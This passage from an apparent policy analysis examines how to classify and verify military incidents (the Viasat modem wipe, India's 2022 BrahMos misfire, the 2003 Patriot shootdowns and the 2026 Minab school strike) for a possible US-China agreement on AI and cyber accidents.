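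Whether a damaged device is replaced also depends on its price. Posting a new broadband modem costs less than sending somebody to fix the old one, but no navy would throw away a ship's radar because its memory had been wiped. If destruction were defined by whether the device was actually replaced, the same wiped memory would count as destruction in a cheap device and disruption in an expensive one. Negotiators could avoid this by asking whether replacement was the only way to restore the function.

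Classifying the attack by time out of service produces yet another result. Some users were back online quickly. In Germany, ENERCON had reconnected just over half of its turbines by 22 March, 26 days after the attack, and ENERCON's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online* reports that figure for 19 April, after 54 days. Under a 30-day limit, the outage would therefore count as disruption at one wind farm and destruction at its neighbor, although the attackers sent both the same commands.

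Much of that difference depended on the victims. ENERCON had secured a large stock of modems and connected some wind farms through the mobile phone network, but many farms had no backup link. A time limit therefore partly measures how well the victim had prepared, which the attacker may not know and does not control. Its one advantage is that it takes account of efforts to prolong an outage. The Viasat attackers went on flooding the servers after wiping the modems, so they evidently cared how long the outage lasted. A test based only on the state of the hardware would miss this.

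The Record reports that thousands of the modems never resumed operation. That figure would include any working modem that a customer unplugged after the new one arrived. It is therefore evidence of how people restored service, but it does not settle whether the old modems were beyond repair.

### How American doctrine measures a loss

The American military has its own vocabulary for these distinctions. In a 2018 manual on cyberspace operations, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff define "deny" as preventing access to a target's function, or its operation or availability, "by a specified level for a specified time". Degrading, disrupting and destroying are all ways to deny. They differ in two quantities, the share of the function lost and the duration of the loss. If a system normally has capacity C and an attack leaves it with capacity c, the share lost is

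L = 1 − c/C.

A radio link that normally carries 100 messages a minute but now carries 40 has lost 60 percent of its function. The definitions below use T for the duration.

| Term | Share of function lost (L) | Duration (T) |
|---|---|---|
| **Degrade** | A specified percentage | Specified if the plan requires it |
| **Disrupt** | 100 percent | Temporary, normally with a planned start and stop |
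| **Destroy** | 100 percent | Irreparable, judged over the span of the conflict |
| **Manipulate** | Not part of the definition | Not part of the definition |

Most of these terms appeared earlier in *The Cyber Warfare Lexicon* (2009). US Strategic Command compiled it because the vocabulary used for bombs and shells described a weapon's effect as damage to people or equipment, and cyber weapons could have other effects that their users needed words for. The lexicon describes degrading as "a function of amount" and disrupting as "a function of time".

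The two quantities help with the Viasat case because anyone who uses them has to name a target. A wiped modem lost all of its function, and if somebody later reset it, the loss was temporary and the attackers had disrupted it. The network lost between 33 and 41 percent of its modems on Colaluca's figures (40,000 of 120,000 at the low end, 45,000 of 110,000 at the high end), so the attackers degraded it. The turbines kept their full ability to generate power but lost all remote maintenance. These descriptions are compatible, and an official who reported one with its target and numbers would be hard to misunderstand.

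The doctrine uses the same words as Melanie Sisson but defines them differently. Sisson treats denial as a form of disruption, and the Joint Chiefs do the reverse. The American definition of "disrupt" also requires complete loss, so an attack that halves the speed of a radio link only degrades it. Sisson has no separate category for partial loss. If the two governments agreed not to disrupt each other's early warning radars, an American officer could read the text as permitting an attack that cut a radar's range by 90 percent.

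The 2009 lexicon defined "destroy" as requiring a permanent and irreparable loss. The 2018 manual keeps "irreparably" but adds that destruction is "scoped according to the span of a conflict", since people can rebuild many targets given enough time and money. This makes sense for a commander, who cares whether the enemy will get a radar back before the fighting ends. But a radar that is out of action for six weeks then counts as destroyed in a month-long war and only disrupted in a year-long one. Nobody can apply the test with confidence during a war, because nobody knows how long the war will last. In peacetime, when Sisson hopes to prevent a crisis, there is no conflict to measure against.

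The definitions suit the planners they were written for. A commander who orders a disruption knows what level of loss the order specifies and when it should end, but the other side knows neither. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge this problem and advise against using the terms for what adversaries do, because the adversary's objectives and intent "may not be known with certainty". They prefer the general phrase "malicious cyberspace activity", which does not help a government that is still trying to decide whether an event was malicious.

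The lexicon does fill one gap in Sisson's lists, which did not cover the burst of radio energy that ruined the frigate's receiver in the earlier example. It classifies jammers, lasers and other directed energy as "kinetic" because they act on physical objects. But this also makes jamming the frigate's radio for ten minutes kinetic, which would alarm anyone who thinks of kinetic attacks as missile strikes.

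Chinese military writers commonly use a simpler pair of terms, "soft kill" and "hard destruction". Jamming and network attacks are soft kill, while missiles and bombs cause hard destruction. The terms distinguish attacks mainly by means and have no equivalent of the two American quantities. The attack on Viasat would be soft kill however long the outage lasted, and a Chinese officer could find it odd to call it destruction. An American officer using the 2018 manual would first want to know how many modems worked again, and when.

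### A system that keeps running with false output

Both quantities depend on the assumption that a function is either available or not. Suppose an intruder alters a navy's ship-tracking system so that it shows every vessel ten kilometers from its true position. The screens still update on time and display the usual number of ships. The share of function lost, measured as capacity, is zero, so by this measure the system has not been degraded, disrupted or destroyed. But a commander who relied on it might fire at the wrong ship, and the false positions are probably more dangerous than a blank screen would be.

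American doctrine covers such cases under "manipulate". The Joint Chiefs list deception, spoofing and falsification as techniques, and note that the affected network "may appear to operate normally" until later effects reveal the attack. But they treat manipulation as a cyberspace attack only when it leads to denial in the physical world, for example when a machine stops because its controller received false readings. It is doubtful whether the definition would cover the false ship positions if they only misled a commander.

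Sisson counts corruption and distortion as disruption, and so does the working definition here, which includes interference that "falsifies" a function. This is the better choice for an agreement meant to prevent crises, since false information can start one. It requires the parties to define a tracking system's function as showing ships in their true positions, not just showing ships. The share of function lost is then the share of output that is wrong, which is much harder to measure than lost capacity. This is especially true of AI models, whose output is sometimes wrong without any interference.

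The duration of a disruption is also hard to define. The false positions may have been on the screen for a month before anyone noticed, and the navy may distrust the system for another month after technicians have corrected it. A reporting duty would have to begin at discovery, because nobody can report a disruption they haven't noticed, but the record would then understate how long officers had been making decisions with false data.

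The Viasat attackers denied people a service and, on the public evidence, did not feed them false information. But they did manipulate the management network, in the lexicon's sense of "controlling or changing a target's functions", by making it send commands that the modems accepted as legitimate. One operation can therefore manipulate one system to disrupt another, and a form that allows only one type of event would leave out either the manipulation or the disruption.

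### When a loss of function is an attack in law

Lawyers have argued over a version of this question for years because the answer determines which rules protect civilians. The strictest targeting rules in the law of armed conflict apply to "attacks". Article 49(1) of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty that China has joined and the United States has not, defines these as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence". Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, professors at the Netherlands Defence Academy, explain in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) that an act is usually considered violent if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Cyber operations often do none of these things in the ordinary sense, so lawyers disagree about whether a non-physical effect can count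 as "damage" and whether data can count as an "object".

The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), a study of cyber operations and international law by an international group of experts, records disagreement over when loss of functionality counts as damage. Most of the experts accepted that it could if restoring functionality required replacing physical components. Some would also have included cases in which the owner had to reinstall the operating system or particular data. On the narrower view, whether the KA-SAT operation was an attack depends on whether the modems needed replacing, and Viasat's report and the British press release conflict on this point. On the wider view, it was probably an attack, since the modems could not connect until somebody had restored their data.

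The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an attack more broadly. It regards an operation designed to disable a computer or network during an armed conflict as an attack, whether the means are kinetic or cyber. It is concerned that a narrow reading would allow an army to shut down civilian services without having to consider the harm to civilians.

States are divided too. France said in 2019 that a cyber operation is an attack if the targeted equipment can no longer provide its service, even temporarily, and the victim has to act to restore it, for example by repairing equipment or reinstalling a network. The wiped modems fit this description well. Israel's deputy attorney general said in 2020 that a cyber operation is an attack only if it is expected to cause physical damage, and that loss of functionality alone is not enough. On that view, wiping 45,000 modems was not an attack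 unless the attackers could expect the outage to cause physical harm.

Pouw and Pijpers use a hypothetical case to show why this matters. Two allied states release the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. It disables several military systems, and the failures spread to civilian systems with severe consequences. One ally considers the operation an attack, so it must verify its targets, take precautions and weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. The other does not consider it an attack, and so does not consider itself bound by those rules. Pouw and Pijpers warn that states may design operations to stay just below the threshold for an attack. They also argue that the dispute comes from applying a law about physical violence to networks, not from AI.

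A US-China text could use much of the French position. The French test is what the victim has to do to restore the service, which the victim knows, and it does not depend on the price of the equipment or the length of the war. But unlike Sisson's distinction, it separates attacks from lesser operations, and would put many disruptions in the same category as destruction.

The legal category of "attack" is also of limited use in the situations that most worry American and Chinese experts. The law of armed conflict applies only once a conflict exists, and Pouw and Pijpers think that most offensive cyber operations take place in peacetime. The word itself can also cause misunderstanding. Governments that spoke of a "cyberattack" on Viasat were using everyday language. A diplomat who objected to the word in an agreement might be worried about its legal meaning under Article 49, while the other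 side thought the objection was about style.

### The turbines nobody was aiming at

Britain, Denmark and the United States concluded that the operation was mainly meant to hit Ukrainian military communications. The German turbines were probably not an intended target. ENERCON called the loss of its maintenance link "collateral damage", and BSI described it as the first known cyber collateral damage of the war in Germany. Cutting the link had no obvious benefit for the invasion, and the turbines kept producing electricity for the German grid.

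The attackers may not have known that the turbines used the network. At the conference in 2023, Colaluca said that a large wind farm had depended on the service "unbeknownst to us". Viasat sold access through distributors and often did not deal with the final customer. If the company that ran the network did not know, the attackers could easily have missed it too, although they had detailed technical knowledge of the system.

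It is much less likely that they failed to expect any effects outside Ukraine. KA-SAT served customers across Europe, and the intruders had reached servers that gave them information about the modems online. In the later phase, they singled out particular terminals to keep off the network. This suggests that they either could have confined the first wave of commands to Ukraine or did not care to try, though it does not prove that they could have. Denmark went further and assessed that Russia "was aware of its destructive effects beyond Ukraine". In its statement, Denmark gave no evidence for this and did not specify whether Russia was aware beforehand or found out when the modems went offline.

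The operation involved at least three states of mind. On the most plausible reading, the attackers meant to cut off modems in Ukraine, expected to cut off others abroad and accepted it, and gave no thought to wind turbines. Sisson's categories offer only one choice, between "intentional" and "accidental/unauthorized". Calling the turbine outage intentional would imply that Russia planned to interfere with German wind power, for which there is no evidence. If the outage were called accidental, it would be in the same category as a drone's video transmission unintentionally drowning out a frigate's radio, and Germany could fairly object that the wiping of its modems was not a mistake.

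The term "collateral effect" in US Strategic Command's lexicon is a little better in this respect. It covers "unintentional or incidental effects" on people or objects that are not lawful military targets, and "incidental" can include harm that the attacker foresaw but did not seek. But the term excludes side effects on lawful military targets. In a war between A and B, it would not apply if A's jamming, meant for the radio on one of B's frigates, also blinded B's early warning radar, although B might take that for the start of a much larger attack.

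A definition could instead classify the act and each of its effects separately. For the turbines, an investigator would record an intentional act and a probably unintended disruption, and note whether the attacker should have expected the disruption. That judgment resembles the legal test of what one can "reasonably expect", and an outside investigator can make it without access to anyone's orders. The investigator would look at how widely the modems were spread, what the intruders could see from the servers they had entered, and whether the intruders tried to limit the commands to Ukraine.

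## The 2022 Indian missile that landed in Pakistan: proving an accident

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and hit a wall near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometers from the border. It injured nobody. India admitted within two days that the missile was its own, so other governments did not have to find out who was behind it, as they had to after the Viasat attack. The dispute was about whether anyone had meant to fire it. No official account mentions AI in the missile, the launcher or the events before the launch, so the case is relevant here only for what it shows about classifying and proving an accident.

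### The flight and India's explanations

The missile was a BrahMos, a supersonic weapon that India developed with Russia. Indian Defence Industries' *Accidental Firing of BrahMos* (2022) reproduces the Pakistani military's account, in which air force controllers detected a fast-moving object inside India at 6:43 pm local time, then saw it turn suddenly toward Pakistan. According to The Wire, the Pakistani air force timed the flight at 406 seconds, 224 of them over Pakistan, so Pakistani commanders had less than four minutes between the border crossing and the impact. The missile was unarmed and Pakistan did not fire back, according to *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022).

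India's first explanation, in a defense ministry statement on 11 March, was that "a technical malfunction led to the accidental firing of a missile" during routine maintenance (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022). Four days later the defense minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that a missile "was accidentally released" during maintenance and inspection. Rediff (2022) reports that he left the exact cause to a formal inquiry and called India's missile system very reliable.

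Pakistan was not satisfied and put seven questions to India in its Press Information Department's *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (2022), a statement of 12 March. One was why India had acknowledged the launch only after Pakistan had announced it and asked for an explanation. Pakistan also demanded a joint investigation because the missile had landed in its territory.

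India investigated alone. On 23 August its air force announced that the inquiry had found "deviation from the Standard Operating Procedures by three officers", and the government dismissed all three, as DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022) reports. Pakistan rejected the findings the next day. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained in *Pakistan rejects India’s purported closure of the incident* (2022) that India had never responded to the demand for a joint inquiry and had evaded the questions about its command system, its safety procedures and the delay.

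More detail came out because one of the dismissed officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, went to court. NDTV reports that he was the unit's engineering officer and that the missile went off during a simulation exercise. According to The Economic Times, the air force told the Delhi High Court that the missile's "combat connectors" were still attached to a junction box, although the crew should have disconnected them before the launcher set off in a road convoy. The air force also said that the crew knew about the connectors and failed to stop the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act of launching the Combat Missile", according to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024).

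Sharma blames the rules and other officers. He told the court that the procedure did not make clear who had to disconnect the missiles after a health check, and that nobody told him when the commanding officer changed the planned exercise. His petition alleges that two officers overrode pop-up safety warnings and ignored a bright red notice about firing a live weapon. The air force dismisses his allegations against the more senior of the two as conjecture. On 7 April 2025, the Delhi High Court recorded in *Ex-Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma versus Union of India & Ors* (2025) that neither side had filed written submissions, and it adjourned the case until September.

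### Malfunction, error, breach or disobedience

India first attributed the launch to an equipment fault and later to crew error. The table applies four possible descriptions to the same launcher, assuming that the connectors carry the launch signal to the missile.

| Description | What would have happened | What would prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical failure** | The electronics fire the missile although nobody has given a launch command | Repairing or redesigning the equipment |
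| **Human error** | A crew member forgets that the connectors are attached and gives a practice command | Training and clearer warnings |
| **Breach of procedure** | The crew knows that the connectors should be off and carries on, expecting no launch | Discipline, or a lock that blocks practice commands while the connectors are on |
| **Unauthorized act** | An officer decides to fire a live missile without orders | Tighter control over who can launch |

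The Quint's *BrahMos ‘Misfire’* asks why the ministry spoke of a malfunction if the cause was a breach of procedure, and whether the two were connected. They could have been, if a worn part or a software fault turned a harmless oversight into a launch. But in the version the air force gave in court, a command reached a missile that the crew had left connected, and the equipment worked as designed. If that version is right, the statement of 11 March was either mistaken or very loosely worded.

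An honest mistake is quite possible, since the ministry was writing two days after the event and before any inquiry. But the authorities also had a commercial reason to prefer the later version. Industry officials told The Wire that the authorities knew talk of a malfunction could harm a $375 million sale of BrahMos batteries to the Philippines. This gives Pakistan, if it is already suspicious, a reason to discount the inquiry's findings, though it does not show that they were false.

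The air force's account fits "breach of procedure" best, although the phrase "unsafe act of launching" is ambiguous. It could describe an officer who pressed a button in a simulation, meaning to give the command but neither intending nor expecting to fire a missile. That launch would be accidental. If the same officer had known that the missile was live and wanted it to fly, the launch would be unauthorized. The radar track, the connectors and the hole in the wall would be the same in both cases, so the classification depends on what the officer believed about the connectors.

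Sharma's complaint points to a cause missing from the table, a flawed procedure. If the procedure never assigned anyone to disconnect the missiles, it is hard to say which officer breached it, and the main fault lay with whoever wrote it. Pakistan's foreign ministry took a similar view when it objected that India was hiding "systemic loopholes" behind individual error. Sharma and the ministry both had an interest in blaming the Indian system instead of three individuals, but India's own conduct gives them some support. According to The Tribune, the air force changed all its procedures for handling missiles in April 2022, four months before it announced that the officers had broken the old ones.

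An agreed accident report form would therefore need space for several causes of one event. It should also let a government correct an early entry without seeming to admit it had lied. If a first report of "technical malfunction" is binding, officials will either delay it until the inquiry ends or defend it after they know it is wrong.

### Why an unauthorized launch would still be India's act

One of Pakistan's seven questions was whether India's armed forces or "some rogue elements" had handled the missile. The answer would have mattered a great deal to Pakistani military planners but might have made very little legal difference.

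The standard rules appear in the UN International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The commission is a group of legal experts that the UN General Assembly created to develop and codify international law. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them widely. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Article 4 attributes the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, to the state.

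Under Article 7, as reproduced in the ICRC's *International Law Commission Report*, the conduct of an organ or official acting in that capacity is the state's act "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". An Indian officer who fired a missile against orders, using an air force launcher and crew, would be acting in an official capacity, so the launch would be India's act even if the government had expressly forbidden it.

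The alternative to this rule would be worse for everyone else, even though the rule may seem harsh on a government whose officer disobeyed orders. Orders are internal documents, and a foreign government cannot check what they said. If disobedience excused the state, any government could escape responsibility by producing an order forbidding what its forces had just done.

Article 7 does not cover private acts, such as a soldier using an army rifle to settle a family quarrel. Nor would it apply if the "rogue elements" Pakistan mentioned were militants who had seized the launcher. Lawyers would then turn to the tests of control over outside groups that Li Qiang discusses in the Chinese glossary. Attributing conduct to a state does not settle whether the conduct broke an obligation, and whether intent matters to that question depends on the obligation.

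Melanie Sisson's joint label "accidental/unauthorized" therefore causes no problem under the law of attribution, which attributes to a state both accidents by its forces and acts of disobedience by their officers. Officials may, however, read "unauthorized" as a disclaimer. In the earlier example of the patrol drone and the frigate, country A might report that an officer had switched on the jammer without authority, and mean that A owed nothing to country B. An American and Chinese text could prevent this misunderstanding with one sentence stating that the categories describe what a government intended and do not alter its responsibility.

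### How much a claim of accident is worth

Pakistan showed restraint for two days before India gave any explanation. Pakistan announced the incident on 10 March and India made its statement on 11 March, so India's explanation cannot account for that early restraint. Pakistani commanders more probably relied on what they could see for themselves, a single missile that carried no warhead and hit nothing of military value.

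Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why a statement adds so little. In its simplest form it uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds of an accident after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | accident) / P(evidence | deliberate)

P(evidence | accident) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the launch was an accident, and P(evidence | deliberate) is the chance of seeing it if somebody ordered the launch. The evidence helps distinguish an accident from a deliberate launch only to the extent that these two chances differ.

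Suppose a missile from A lands in B, and B's officials put the probability of an accident at 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3. A then announces that it was an accident. Perhaps 95 percent of governments that had lost control of a missile would say so, but a government that had fired on purpose and wanted to avoid retaliation would say the same. If 95 percent of those governments would also claim an accident, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the announcement leaves B's odds at 1 to 3.

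The table gives invented figures for other things A might do. Each row starts again from 25 percent.

| What A does | Chance if accidental | Chance if deliberate | Ratio | New probability of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says it was an accident | 95% | 95% | 1 | 25% |
| Shares logs that it could have rewritten | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 27% |
| Shares logs that it could not have altered | 60% | 10% | 6 | 67% |
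| Opens the launcher to B's inspectors | 50% | 5% | 10 | 77% |
| Refuses an inspection | 50% | 95% | 0.53 | 15% |

An offer of inspection is persuasive because any government that makes one gives away secrets, but a lying government also risks exposure. The inspectors' findings can then change the odds again. If they find a launcher that matches A's story, which might happen 90 percent of the time after a real accident and 30 percent after a staged one, the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds in favor of an accident then rise from 10:3 to 10:1, a probability of 91 percent.

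The last row matters most for the Indian case, because Pakistan treated India's silence about a joint inquiry as a sign that India had something to hide. In the example, a refusal lowers the probability of an accident only from 25 to 15 percent, because half of the honest governments refuse too. Pratidin Time reports that the Indian government told the Delhi court it had considered a court martial of the three officers "inexpedient", partly because the evidence was sensitive. A government that is wary of putting such evidence before its own military judges is unlikely to show it to Pakistani investigators, whatever the evidence contains.

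Singh's remark about reliability weakened India's case, presumably unintentionally. The more reliable a missile is, the less likely it is to be launched by accident, and the more suspicious a stray one looks. If B believed A's assurances and started from a 5 percent chance of an accident instead of 25, the offer of inspection would raise the figure only to about 34 percent. Armed forces that want to be believed when they report an accident have to admit that they have accidents, and Colin Kahl's proposed joint classification of failures would give them a way to do so.

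A deliberate launch could also have been an attack, a test of Pakistan's air defenses, or a warning. The missile was unarmed, which is strong evidence against an attack, because a government that wanted to hurt Pakistan would be unlikely to send a single missile without a warhead. It is only weak evidence against a test or a warning, since a government might use an unarmed missile for either. Ruling out an attack may be enough for a commander deciding whether to fire back, but not for a diplomat who has to record whether the launch was intentional.

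Some of the best public evidence that the launch was an accident comes from Sharma's lawsuit. He has reason to embarrass the government that dismissed him, and if a superior had ordered the launch, saying so would be a powerful defense. Yet both he and the air force describe an accident and argue about whose fault it was. Secrecy rules may limit what he can say in public, and Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani think tank, accuses the Indian air force and state-controlled media of releasing "selectively curated information" about the proceedings. The suit also began about a year after the launch, which would be too late to calm a crisis.

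### The Track II exercise and the missing experiments

American and Chinese experts became similarly pessimistic about accident claims after roleplaying one. The former senior American official who spoke anonymously to Vincent described the exercise, which involved two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. A weapon belonging to one hit the other's aircraft and killed the pilot. The country that owned the weapon had to show that an algorithm had gone wrong and that nobody had intended the death.

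The participants soon saw that it could not. The official said that between countries as suspicious of each other as the United States and China, "nobody's going to believe either side". The official thought the solution was to do a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency before anything went wrong. The weapon's owner could use only the first row of the table because it had prepared nothing that would make the other rows possible.

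This is one person's recollection of an exercise, with no record of how many people took part or how they reached their conclusion. It also concerns belief rather than retaliation. Pakistan publicly rejected India's account but did not retaliate. However, the BrahMos killed nobody, and a government whose pilot had been killed would face much more pressure to respond.

Researchers could test whether a claim of accident or machine error reduces support for retaliation, but no published wargame or survey experiment appears to have done so. There is therefore no measured effect size to replace the invented percentages.

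The wargame closest to this case is in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compares human experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The players advised the American president and set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training, then told every team that the weapon had not performed as intended. Because every game included the failure, the results cannot show what difference it made. The players were also on the side whose weapon had failed, so they did not have to decide whether to believe another country's claim of an accident.

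Recent surveys have covered related questions. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments on a representative sample of the American public. They varied how much autonomy a system had and measured, among other things, how much people blamed drone operators for a mistake that killed civilians. The respondents judged mistakes in the use of AI on the battlefield, not a foreign government's excuse for killing Americans.

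A 2026 experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues covered the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion in similar ways across the four countries, and that whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. The design is a useful model because it included Chinese respondents, but the experiment measured support for the weapons.

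*How Do Civilians Assign Blame and Praise amidst Civil Conflict?* (Pechenkina and Argo, 2019), an older study, comes nearer to the victim's point of view. It surveyed Palestinian civilians about Israeli riot control methods that had good or bad consequences. Respondents held the Israeli forces more responsible for bad outcomes than for good ones, and those exposed to violence assigned still more responsibility for the bad ones. If people judge foreign rivals in the same way, claims of accident will be least convincing after the incidents that do the most harm. However, riot control is very different from a missile launch, and the study did not ask about retaliation. People may also believe a foreign government's denial more than Bayes' rule would justify.

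A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could describe the same fatal incident to American and Chinese respondents, and randomly add no explanation, a bare claim of machine error, or a claim backed by an offer of inspection. The difference in support for retaliation between the last two groups would show whether evidence that is burdensome to provide persuades the public as well as it should in theory. Officials would be a better sample than the public, but far harder to recruit.

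### Standards for an investigation

The former official told Vincent that neither China nor the United States was likely to let the other lead an inquiry into its military. The participants were instead trying to write standards for what happens after an incident, so that each side could trust the other to find the cause and fix the problem before returning the weapon to service.

A proposal along these lines appeared in December 2024. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Washington research institute CNAS, summarizes a white paper in which American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on 22 practices after almost two years of unofficial talks. The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), recommends that governments and international agencies consider standards for investigating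 "high consequence incidents" that occur when armed forces use AI in exercises or operations.

The standards might cover four matters:

- which incidents require an investigation, and whether it should take place within or beyond national jurisdiction;
- how investigators work, including their access to secret information about the system and what they may publish;
- how the state repairs the fault and limits further harm;
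- how much it discloses about the incident, the investigation and the repair.

The experts agreed on these headings and left the content to governments. Their agreement is still notable because Indian participants accepted, at least as a question worth considering, the kind of outside investigation that Pakistan had requested and not received. The Indian participants did not speak for their government, and the text does not mention the BrahMos.

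The Indian launch is a good test of the first heading. The official suggested to Vincent that an incident might be a death or the loss of a major asset, anything from a tank to a ship. By that standard the launch might not count. It killed nobody, Pakistan lost part of a wall, and the Indian government put its own loss at 240 million rupees, or about $3 million. Yet a government lawyer told the Delhi court in March 2023 that the launch could have led to war, as The Wire reports. Sisson's categories have the same weakness, because they would class the event as the accidental destruction of a wall's function. A threshold based only on losses would exclude the near misses from which two rivals could learn the most with the least harm. The threshold should also count what an event, such as a missile crossing a border, could plausibly have caused.

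Jurisdiction and secrecy are harder to settle, but there are options between a joint inquiry and a purely internal one. A state could investigate its own accident and still commit itself in advance to answering a fixed list of questions. Pakistan's list would be a reasonable first draft. Besides the question about rogue elements and the one about the delay, which is a matter for notification duties, it asked:

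- what procedures India had for preventing accidental launches, and what had happened in this case;
- what type of missile it was;
- what path it had flown, and why it had turned toward Pakistan;
- whether it had a self-destruct mechanism, and if so why this had not worked;
- whether India kept its missiles ready to launch during routine maintenance.

India could have answered several of these questions without giving outsiders access to a launcher. The flight path would have been the most useful answer because Pakistan could have compared it with its own radar records. India would have risked exposure by giving a false answer, and that risk makes evidence more credible than a statement alone. The question about self-destruction is more sensitive because the answer could help an enemy defeat the missile.

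If the system used AI, B would also want to know which version of the model was running, what data it had received before the event, who had approved its last update, and how many other systems used the same version. The white paper recommends that states publish some of the groundwork in peacetime where security allows, including the criteria they use to judge the severity of possible AI accidents. If A had published those criteria before its drone silenced the frigate's radio, B could at least check whether A was applying them or had invented new ones for this incident.

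## Attacks that hit the wrong target: Patriot in 2003 and Minab in 2026

According to the Indian air force, nobody meant to fire a live missile. In other cases, the attackers mean to destroy the target but are wrong about what it is. American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 after misidentifying them, and in 2026 an American missile strike hit a school in Iran. Such events can accurately be called both "intentional" and "accidental", which is a problem for any scheme that requires officials to choose one.

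### Friendly aircraft mistaken for missiles

Patriot is an American air defense system. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, its software labels each one, and either the crew or the software can launch interceptors. The 2003 version relied on rules written by engineers rather than on a trained AI model. The shootdowns are relevant here because people acted on a machine's label.

On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software labeled it an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired in self-defense, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, published in May 2004, the crew had about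 one minute to decide.

The British inquiry identified several causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado met those criteria as it came in to land. The Patriot crew's training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had little information about other aircraft in the area. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably lost power without the airmen knowing. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

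On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, found that the unit had mistaken the fighter for an Iraqi ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in his 2018 book *Army of None* that a commander who believed a missile was coming ordered the launchers from standby to ready, to prepare for a possible shot. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. On this account, nobody decided to shoot at that moment, because people had already chosen a mode that let the system fire without a further decision.

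In a January 2005 report summary, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's identification equipment worked poorly and that batteries knew too little about what other units could see. It also found that Patriot's way of operating was a poor match for this war. The system was largely automatic because it was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq, Patriot units faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights. The board recommended giving operators more control.

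With those numbers, even a small error rate is dangerous. Suppose that every flight passed one Patriot radar and that the software mistook one flight in 1,000 for a missile, raising 41 false alarms. If it also detected all nine real missiles, 41 of its 50 alarms, or 82 percent, would be for friendly aircraft. At one mistake in 10,000 flights, nearly a third of the alarms would still be false. These error rates are invented, but anyone could have done the same calculation before the war. A crew trained to trust the label had little reason to do it in the minute they had.

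### What is known about the strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The death toll is still uncertain. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), gives 156, including 120 children. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story in Gulf News, cites Iranian state media's figure of 168.

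There is strong evidence that the missiles were American. An Associated Press investigation found that at least one US missile hit the school. A fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council counted two cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* concludes that guided weapons directly hit the school building, along with 12 structures in the compound. The UN mission also found that the building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at a target next door.

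The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and the White House dismissed the UN findings. But China's state broadcaster CCTV (2026), relaying American press reports, says that some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not published its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. The investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, according to a report carried by the American television station KEYT. In that report, an official attributed the delay to the need to look further into failures that went back years. Members of Congress demanded publication in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned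 to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to EconoTimes.

Four days later, a Tehran court held its first hearing in a civil case over the strike, according to *‘They never came home’* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster Press TV. The families and survivors who spoke there can describe the harm, but the evidence of what the attackers believed is in American files.

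Most public information about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. O'Connor sums up their explanations as outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outdated intelligence has the most support. American records listed the site as a military facility, although commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. CCTV reports that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system with no link to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found the analyst's missed note and the unconnected systems to be the two central failures.

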